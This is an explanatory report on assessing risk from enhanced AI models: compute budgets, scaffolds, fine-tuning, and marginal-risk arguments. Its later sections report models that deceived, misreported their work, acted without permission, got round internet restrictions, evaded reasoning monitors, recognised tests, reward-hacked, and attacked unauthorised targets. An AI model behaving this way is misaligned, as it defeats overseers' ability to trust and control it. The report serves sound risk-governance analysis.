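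Runs with the larger budget were still cheap, averaging around $10 and never reaching $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. A test that stops at 2 million tokens doesn't measure performance at larger budgets that almost any attacker could afford.

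The effect looks even larger when measured by the length of tasks that models can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models' horizon for 80% success on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

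The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because AISI said in May that the longest task in this set would take a person 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. A simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours provides firmer evidence. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

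Results in other subjects are mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple scaffold and large budgets on five tests outside hacking. The models could submit any number of answers, and in some runs they were told whether each was right. Each model had five runs per task under each condition. The table shows how much the models gained from budgets larger than published evaluations typically allow.

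| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

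The first two averages are uncertain, with margins of about 11 and 10 points, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens, raising it to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

A generous starting budget can't explain the result on HealthBench, where the models barely improved despite getting over 600 times the usual number of tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. Laboratory plans are harder to check, so the steep rise in hacking ability may not carry over to biology, although one medical test is weak evidence for that. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible reasons for the flat result, including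 an unsuitable scaffold and a grader that can't distinguish good answers from better ones.

McFadyen and colleagues' scoring also somewhat overstates the models' performance because, like pass@k, it counts the best answer submitted in a run. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

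### Better tools for a model that already works well

METR (2024) tried to separate the contributions of fine-tuning and tools. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that METR had not used while developing its agents, ranging from fixing a server to answering hard science questions. With the same basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded on 5% of tasks, while the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned and updated by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

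METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold. It added tools, rewrote the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than the basic one.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. It also lacked full access to the weights, so a determined developer might have got past 38%. Still, the contrast suggests that a model gets most of its gain from the first competent round of fine-tuning and less from later work.

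A newer comparison had a similar result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two models with their developers' own programming scaffolds in place of METR's general-purpose ones. It then recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, or about as often as not, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

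Some programmers find this hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent progress in practical programming came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's measurements miss it because METR doesn't use them. In the comments, someone from METR replied that METR had tested both products, but agreed that it had too few long tasks. Both sides could be right, because METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was there to respond.

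These results seem to conflict with Astra's 37 points, since Astra was also a finished commercial model. They probably differ because METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, while the Standard harness lacked a kind of memory that the model had learned to rely on. Removing an obstacle like that can add much more than refining a decent set-up usually does. The models also differ in age. AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so METR's findings on two 2025 models may not hold for those of late 2026.

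### Gains on one test and gains across tasks

A gain on one test is weak evidence of added risk unless it carries over to dangerous tasks. In the 2023 survey, the model that learned to use tools had a compute-equivalent gain above 20 on maths and factual questions but almost none in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. Davidson and colleagues found an even wider spread for the training that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions. The gain was more than 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, which the training had rewarded, but little or nothing on many standard language tests.

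Evidence that a gain is general is stronger when several unrelated tests agree. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit repeated answers raised its best score on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. METR's 25-point gain from OpenAI's fine-tuning came from a mix of 12 kinds of task. Astra's gain from its harness, by contrast, comes from one set of games with fixed rules. Keeping earlier reasoning would probably help with any long task, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller than in those games.

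Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching a model how to take the test. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) looked for this effect. Before training, the small models it studied often ran out of space before finishing an answer, in one case on 82.8% of problems in a maths test. The paper attributes 69% to 100% of the improvement to better reasoning and the rest to finishing more answers.

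One 2-billion-parameter model trained on three sets of maths problems also improved on three other tests. It gained 20.0 points on simple word problems, 2.5 on competition maths and 11.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain on word problems looks real. The science gain is doubtful because the score rose from 12.5% to 23.7%, and guessing would get 25% on GPQA's usual four-choice questions. The model may have started giving answers that the grader could read.

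Saturated tests understate gains. AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest hacking tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, which left wide upper error bars on their time horizons. No enhancement could have shown much effect on those tasks. Astra's results may have the same problem. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter, where the score was already 96.7%. Good memory may make extra reasoning unnecessary in these games, or the test may have had no room left to show the benefit.

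Even on a harder test, the combined gain from separate enhancements is often smaller than the sum of their individual gains. In the worked example, two enhancements worth 7 points each would give 14 points together if they helped with different problems, and their compute-equivalent gains would multiply to about 25. If the second fixed mostly the same mistakes as the first and added only 3 points, the combined gain would be 10. Davidson and colleagues suspected that such overlap is common but had too little data to study it.

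One of their examples shows how uneven the gains can be. The team behind AlphaCode, a programming system, added six enhancements one at a time to a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of problems it solved started at 6.7% and then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Two enhancements produced most of the gain, and the share fell slightly after three others, though adding them in a different order might have given a different pattern.

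Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefit of prompting. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave models 16 labelled examples to help them tell AI-written text from human writing. In four of five comparisons, the examples helped the raw pre-trained model more than its fine-tuned version, but the difference was statistically clear only for OLMo 2 7B, where the benefit almost vanished after fine-tuning. In the fifth comparison, the examples clearly helped the fine-tuned version more.

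Repeated attempts seem to be losing value in a similar way as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate of one long attempt with the chance that at least one of ten shorter attempts would succeed (pass@10), using the same total budget. On every test, the newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six did worse when it was split. An assessor therefore can't estimate how far a model could still improve just by multiplying the gains published for older models. This uncertainty is one reason developers keep a safety buffer between a measured score and a threshold.

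## Whether a better-performing model is a new risk

Improving a released model may change the harm people should expect from it, assessors' estimate of that harm, or both. People arguing about "new risk" often confuse the two, so it helps to define them separately.

### Actual risk and assessed risk

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. This is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of an attack that costs $100 million adds $1 million to the total.

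Actual risk is this sum given the real state of the world, including who has the model, what tools they have and how well their targets can defend themselves. Assessed risk is an estimate of that sum. When an engineer finds an old crack in a bridge, the assessed risk of collapse rises even though the bridge is no weaker than before. If a lorry damages the bridge and nobody notices, the actual risk rises, but the assessed risk stays the same until somebody finds the damage.

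*CENTRY* concludes that risk is not a fixed property of a model alone, because it can change with the data, computing resources, algorithm or conditions of use. People who say that an improvement adds no risk are usually thinking instead of the most that anyone could ever get out of the weights.

### The claim that an improvement only corrects an estimate

In the hypothetical case of the 100 hacking tasks, a model scored 40 at release and 65 after a month of fine-tuning. The argument that this added no risk has two premises and a conclusion:

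1. A proper assessment covers what people could make a model do, as well as what it does during the tests.
2. The score of 65 was within reach on the day of release.
3. A proper assessment would therefore have counted it already, so the improvement corrects an estimate and changes nothing in the world.

The first premise has good support. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best enhancements available, so that the results cover more than the bare pre-trained model. A former OpenAI employee goes further in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, calling for tests of versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was little evidence that it was doing so. If a company could have spent a month fine-tuning its model before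 release and chose not to, calling the 65 a new risk excuses the company too easily.

The second premise is harder to defend. A commenter on the post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people later fine-tune it and build better scaffolds for it. The post's author mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

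The argument depends largely on whether "within reach" includes methods that nobody has invented yet, a question that also applies to the definition of elicited capability. If it does, the argument rules out new risk by definition. If it includes only what a competent tester could have found on a realistic budget, a month of ordinary fine-tuning would count, but a technique that nobody had thought of would not.

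Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown methods with a safety buffer, so that protective measures start well below the level that would cause concern. As an example they cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and met a threshold if it passed half the tasks. In the hypothetical case, a company that expected later gains of up to 25 points would act at 35 instead of 60, so the score of 40 would have triggered the stronger safeguards. But the buffer depends on an accurate forecast of later gains, and measured gains vary enormously.

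Improving a model can raise its risk even if the forecast made at release was perfect. Suppose the expected harm over the next year is 1 unit if nobody makes the improvement and 9 units if somebody makes it straight away, and that the two are equally likely. The correct estimate at release is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 units. If somebody makes the improvement the next day, the correct estimate becomes 9. The assessor made no mistake, but the risk rose by 4 units because an improvement that might not have happened did. The estimate would have stayed the same only if the improvement had been certain from the start.

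### Risk and the cost of an ability

A different argument is that the harm an ability does depends partly on how many people can use it and what it costs them. If an improvement makes an ability affordable to almost everyone when only a few could afford it before, it raises the actual risk, even if the ability was already in the model's weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 groups can each spend $1,000,000 on getting a model to do something dangerous, 1,000 groups can spend $10,000, and 100,000 groups can spend $100. The table shows how many groups can afford to do that at three prices.

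| Cost of reaching the ability | Groups with $1,000,000 | Groups with $10,000 | Groups with $100 | Total able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,010 |
| $50 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,010 |

When the cost falls from $500,000 to $50, the number of groups that can afford it rises from 10 to 101,010. If one group in 10,000 wants to do harm, regardless of its budget, the expected number that are both willing and able rises from 0.001 to about 10.

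An evaluator who tests the model with a budget of $500,000 could miss this entirely, because the best score at that budget may be the same before and after. Elicited capability has risen only at low budgets, but those are the budgets most of the groups have. A correct prediction that 100,000 more groups will have the ability next year doesn't give it to them today, so the improvement does more than correct an estimate, even if a good assessor would have predicted the fall in price.

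The cost argument is weaker when an attack has other large costs. If the attack also needs a laboratory that costs $200,000, the total falls from $700,000 to $200,050, and the same 10 groups can pay. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about biological attacks, where access to information might not be a major barrier. It cites two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed, compared with the internet. Those studies tested much older models, but the point about other barriers still holds.

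The objection narrows the argument without defeating it, because an assessor can estimate the whole cost separately for each threat. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does something like this for hacking. Its scenarios, which include phishing and ransomware against small firms, cover several classes of attacker. For each scenario, it estimates the risk without AI and how much AI adds. Hacking needs less equipment than biology, so making an ability cheaper probably matters more there.

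Easier access to these abilities also helps defenders. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open-weight models' ability to find software flaws added little risk, partly because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Models are now far better at hacking, so we can't assume the 2024 judgement still holds. But the benefit to defenders is still a reason not to assume that a 10,000-fold rise in the number of groups with these abilities would mean a 10,000-fold rise in harm.

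### Ability that a user can buy

Users can get better answers from an unchanged model by paying for more computation per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that quality then depends on how much people can spend, whereas previously everyone got much the same quality for about a dollar a day. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in computation at the time of use as equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training computation. A model pre-trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would then perform like one pre-trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or roughly 10^27. Ord adds that with many techniques, more computation eventually stops helping, though developers were quickly finding ways past this limit.

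This complicates rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ord says such rules aim to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects. If a rule also counted computation at the time of use, whether it covered a model would depend on what each user does with it, so the same weights could exceed the threshold when a government uses them but not when a student does.

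High running costs also limit how far an ability spreads. Ord argues that open-weight models become less dangerous if each user has to pay for vast amounts of computation, because having the weights then covers only a small part of the expense. An upgrade that makes a model cheaper to run can therefore add risk without raising its best score.

Other researchers have proposed controls on use. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls current policy on computation "a governance of training" and describes a growing view that training thresholds work as a first screen but not on their own. It sorts possible controls on use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready the technology is for each. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who leave out the computation spent running a model risk underestimating the model's effect on the world. It suggests that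 heavy users may need cloud services, which could check who their customers are. That check would work better if an attacker had to spend $500,000 rather than $50, because spending $50 would not distinguish an attacker from other customers.

### Comparing an improvement with what others already offer

The third argument accepts that an improvement can add risk, but only to the extent that it goes beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The argument goes like this:

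1. What matters in deciding about a release is the difference it makes to the world.
2. If other developers already offer an ability with equal or weaker safeguards, another model with the same ability makes little difference.
3. An improvement that only matches what others offer therefore adds little risk and doesn't call for stronger safeguards.

In AI policy, the idea grew out of the debate about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, credits the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* with inviting people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues then turned this comparison into a procedure, drawing on computer security. The assessor names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds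 to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their procedure to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also used it to show that fine-tuning can create a marginal risk even where older tools existed. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, but someone could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and others could then use that version without any expertise. They say the procedure doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it can't settle a release decision by itself.

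Within a year the approach had wide backing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers' safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

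Marginal risk is attractive partly because differences are easier to measure than totals. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, note that assessors often don't know the true outcomes for either a new system or the process it replaces, because these are expensive to establish or take years to appear. Comparing the two avoids some of that difficulty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but with the increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

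However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose people with only a search engine complete 10 of the 100 hacking tasks, the company's previous model completes 40 and a rival's model completes 63. An upgrade that completes 65 improves on these baselines by 55, 25 and 2 tasks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers' policies inconsistent about whether the baseline includes AI models already available. Some threats have no earlier baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates existing risks from historical rates, but notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

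The comparison with rivals is the most contested. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how it entered company policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to announce any such change, to stay more protective than the other developer and to act only if the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to rivals' models.

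Williams and colleagues question the second premise. A rival's model would make a company's safeguards pointless only if attackers knew about that model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Accidents don't fit the premise either, because bad health advice from a second model reaches additional users. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of a loss of control, the combined chance is almost 2%. The company would also have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected, which is difficult because developers struggle to assess even their own models.

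### How small steps add up

Critics of marginal risk also object to the conclusion, because small increases can add up. Suppose a rule lets any developer release a model without stronger safeguards if it scores at most 5 points above the best one available. If the best model scores 40, four releases could reach the danger line of 60 without breaking the rule. They might come from four different companies, each of which could truthfully say it added only 5 points.

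Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that moving baselines can hide a rise in total risk in this way. They contrast this with industries that set absolute limits, such as US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how other aircraft perform. European transport regulators do use a relative rule, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that rule keeps standards from falling, while the clauses about rivals allow a developer to lower its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and calls judging each open-weight release against the developer's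 last one a "slippery slope".

A blunter critique, *marginal risk is bs*, notes that a developer can make each increase in risk look acceptable by splitting the same progress into smaller steps. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by ten points a month. The post also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't excused just because another laboratory is equally careless.

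A commenter replied that risks can't simply be added together when one disaster is enough. In the commenter's invented example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or 86.4%. With three, it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or 89.3%, so the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction to the arithmetic, but the example also shows that a developer can add little risk even when the total risk is very high.

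Defenders of marginal risk can answer by fixing the baseline, for example at the technology of 2023. The four releases would then add up to a visible increase of 20 points. But this weakens the original argument, because matching a rival's model no longer counts as adding nothing. A fixed baseline also overstates what one company can prevent by holding back if a dangerous ability is already free to download. Comparison with rivals is therefore useful for estimating what one company's safeguards can achieve, while a fixed baseline or an absolute limit is better for deciding whether total risk has become too high. The rivals' clauses use an estimate of what one company's safeguards can achieve to help decide whether total risk is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

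### Four events that people run together

A model's score can rise from 40 to 65 for several different reasons, and these affect its actual and assessed risk differently.

| Event | Actual risk | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator fine-tunes the model in private | Almost unchanged | Changes |
| A developer ships an improved model | Changes | Changes if someone tests the new version |
| A user fine-tunes a copy | Changes, by an amount that depends on who gets it | Usually unchanged |
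| Someone publishes a method that improves many models | Changes for all of them | Unchanged until someone retests them |

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in a secure laboratory learns what it could do without giving anyone else that capability. The actual risk rises slightly, because someone could steal the improved copy or leak the method, but it can also fall if the developer responds by strengthening its safeguards. The claim that an improvement only corrects an estimate of the risk fits this case well.

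When a developer releases the improved model, every user may get the added ability at once, at the ordinary price. That changes the actual risk even if the developer's earlier tests predicted the new score exactly. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on the whole risk profile, since better safeguards can outweigh a gain in ability. If the developer doesn't test the new version, the assessed risk still describes the old one.

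An assessor may never hear about a copy of a model that a user has fine-tuned. If only that user has the copy, the change in actual risk depends on the user's intentions. If the user posts the new weights online, the ability becomes easier to get for everyone who can run them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that users can give an open model new abilities, combine it with other systems or use it for tasks that no risk assessment covered, and that the developer can't undo this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a comparison with other models at release isn't enough to determine how much harm later changes could cause.

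A published method can raise the actual risk from many models on the same day, without any new release. Davidson and colleagues note that monitoring large training runs wouldn't detect such cheap enhancements. Comparing models with one another wouldn't either. If a new scaffold raises every leading model's score from 40 to 65, each still matches its rivals, so its marginal risk relative to them is zero.

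## Changes in behaviour that come with gains in skill

An upgrade can make a model riskier without making it any better at dangerous tasks, because risk also depends on what the model tends to do. Suppose two versions of the hypothetical hacking model both score 65 on the 100 tasks. One refuses to attack a network unless the user has the owner's permission, and stops when it reaches a computer outside the agreed target. The other has had extra training to make it finish more jobs, and it now attacks without permission and continues beyond the agreed target. A company would be wrong to give the two versions the same safeguards, even though their scores are equal.

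Fine-tuning can produce a difference like this by accident, since the same weights hold a model's skills and its habits.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken what the model learned. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions with nothing harmful in them, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A likely reason is that the new examples always showed the model helping and never showed it declining. These models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today. (People can also remove refusals on purpose, most easily from downloaded weights, but here nobody was trying to.)

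Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training could affect a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. *Nature* later published the work. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in smaller models by fine-tuning them on other kinds of bad examples, including harmful medical advice.

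These experiments show that bad habits can spread, but not that training for skill creates them, because no developer would train a product to write insecure code in order to improve it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case closer to ordinary skill training. Claude learned to collect the reward in a coding task without properly doing the work, and the habit spread into lying and sabotage. Reinforcement learning carries this danger whenever the checker accepts work that only looks finished.

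### The fall in urgent-care advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues also ran their own experiment using Turner's set-up. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on deliberately wrong medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking help in time. They then gave the model 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and counted how often it recommended immediate care.

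The rate fell from 29.0% (27 of the 93 cases) to 10.8% (10 cases). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points, and three fine-tuning runs with different random starting conditions all ended between 8.6% and 10.8%. The count relied on a list of urgency phrases, which could miss unusual wording, but safety ratings from another AI model also fell. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original model's answers averaged 3.57 and the fine-tuned version's averaged 1.97.

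As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on correct medical advice with identical settings. Its rate rose to 36.6%, though that rise could be due to chance. The drop was therefore caused by the wrong advice rather than by fine-tuning itself, and the experiment is no evidence that teaching a model medicine makes it less careful.

In a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the same kind of bad advice cut the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 46.2% to 2.2%. The control this time, a copy fine-tuned on creative writing, still recommended urgent care in 48.4% of cases. Ciaperoni and colleagues then added the words "but it's probably something serious" to every description. This made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often, but not the creative-writing copy. The copy's weaker response looks like an accidental side effect of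 harmless training, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for the two increases overlap heavily (2.2 to 17.2 points for the original and −4.3 to 12.9 for the copy).

The researchers also partly reversed the damage in the small model. As it wrote its answers, they replaced the signals in one of its last layers with those from the original model, which raised its urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The opposite swap lowered the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. They also pushed the fine-tuned model towards safer advice by adjusting the signals in that layer directly, without changing any weights. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model's advice more than its knowledge, although they didn't test its medical knowledge separately.

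Prompts can change behaviour too. Ciaperoni and colleagues gave another model, Steerling-8B, three short examples of confident diagnoses before each of 45 medical questions. It then used an average of 0.56 more phrases such as "definitely" per answer. More surprisingly, ten examples about tasks like debugging code and planning projects added 0.49 cautionary phrases per answer to the same questions. Both changes are small and last only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. But someone improving a prompt for one purpose could easily overlook its effect on another.

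### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

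The tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to give up on difficult tasks.

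The improvement and the second problem may have the same cause. An agent that can't open a file it needs might stop and ask, or it might look for another way in. Training that rewards finished work favours looking for another way in, which is useful if the user would allow it and dangerous otherwise. Jain described a choice of this kind and told the *Journal* that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes this remark.

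The case is good evidence that an upgraded model can be better at its job and behave worse, and that a developer may hold it back solely because of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because it is unclear whether OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra by fine-tuning GPT-6 Astra or started from a new base. Reuters also gives no rates for either problem, so the size of the change is hard to judge. Some coverage appeared alongside news that an OpenAI agent had got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, but Mint reports that OpenAI said this was a different model.

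Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 versions. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may or may not have come from that work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

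The new version seems to have some of the same faults. OpenAI's card, as quoted by thezvi, says the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This resembles the reporting problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, though it is presumably milder. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so it adjusted their refusals. thezvi considers this only a partial fix.

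Two other changes make GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour harder to check. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its good results may be a weaker guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This gain in skill directly weakens a safeguard, and hacking and biology scores would not reflect it.

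### Upgrades that behave better

Skill and good behaviour can also improve together, as they did in Mythos 5.2. OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra in September. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise. The company then built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an unauthorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

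These figures need some caution because a developer that builds a test around a known incident may also train its model with that incident in mind, and good behaviour in similar situations might not carry over to others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about how the test related to the incident and the training. It also warned that the absence of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

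AISI's results show why that warning matters. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it depends on. The attacks took place in simulations and harmed no real systems. Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. A claim that a model is "better behaved" should therefore describe the setting, much as a claim about an elicited capability should state the budget used.

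Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of improvements like these. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. The stronger argument for fine-tuning is that developers ordinarily use it to teach models restraint. OpenAI, for instance, trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. The medical experiment also supports this argument, since training on correct advice left the model at least roughly as careful as before. These examples suggest that the content of further training matters more than whether it takes place.

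Developers can also use fine-tuning to remove dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. If it works, the modified model can do less harm than the original, even when someone gets past its refusals. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that removing skills or knowledge is much easier than adding them. The study offers no experiment in support, though damaging a complicated system plausibly takes less effort than improving it.

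It is harder to confirm that unlearning has removed the knowledge. A model that no longer answers questions about a dangerous virus may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped revealing it. Fine-tuning often recovered hidden abilities in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, so a careful tester would try to recover the knowledge the same way. If it returned after training on a handful of examples that didn't contain it, unlearning had mostly changed the model's behaviour.

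### Measuring how far a model has changed

Pacchiardi and colleagues asked when a modified model differs enough from the original to count as a new one, a distinction that also has consequences under EU law. They propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing either the two models' capability profiles or their answers to each question. An easier option is to predict the change from facts about the modification, such as how much computation it used.

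A capability profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

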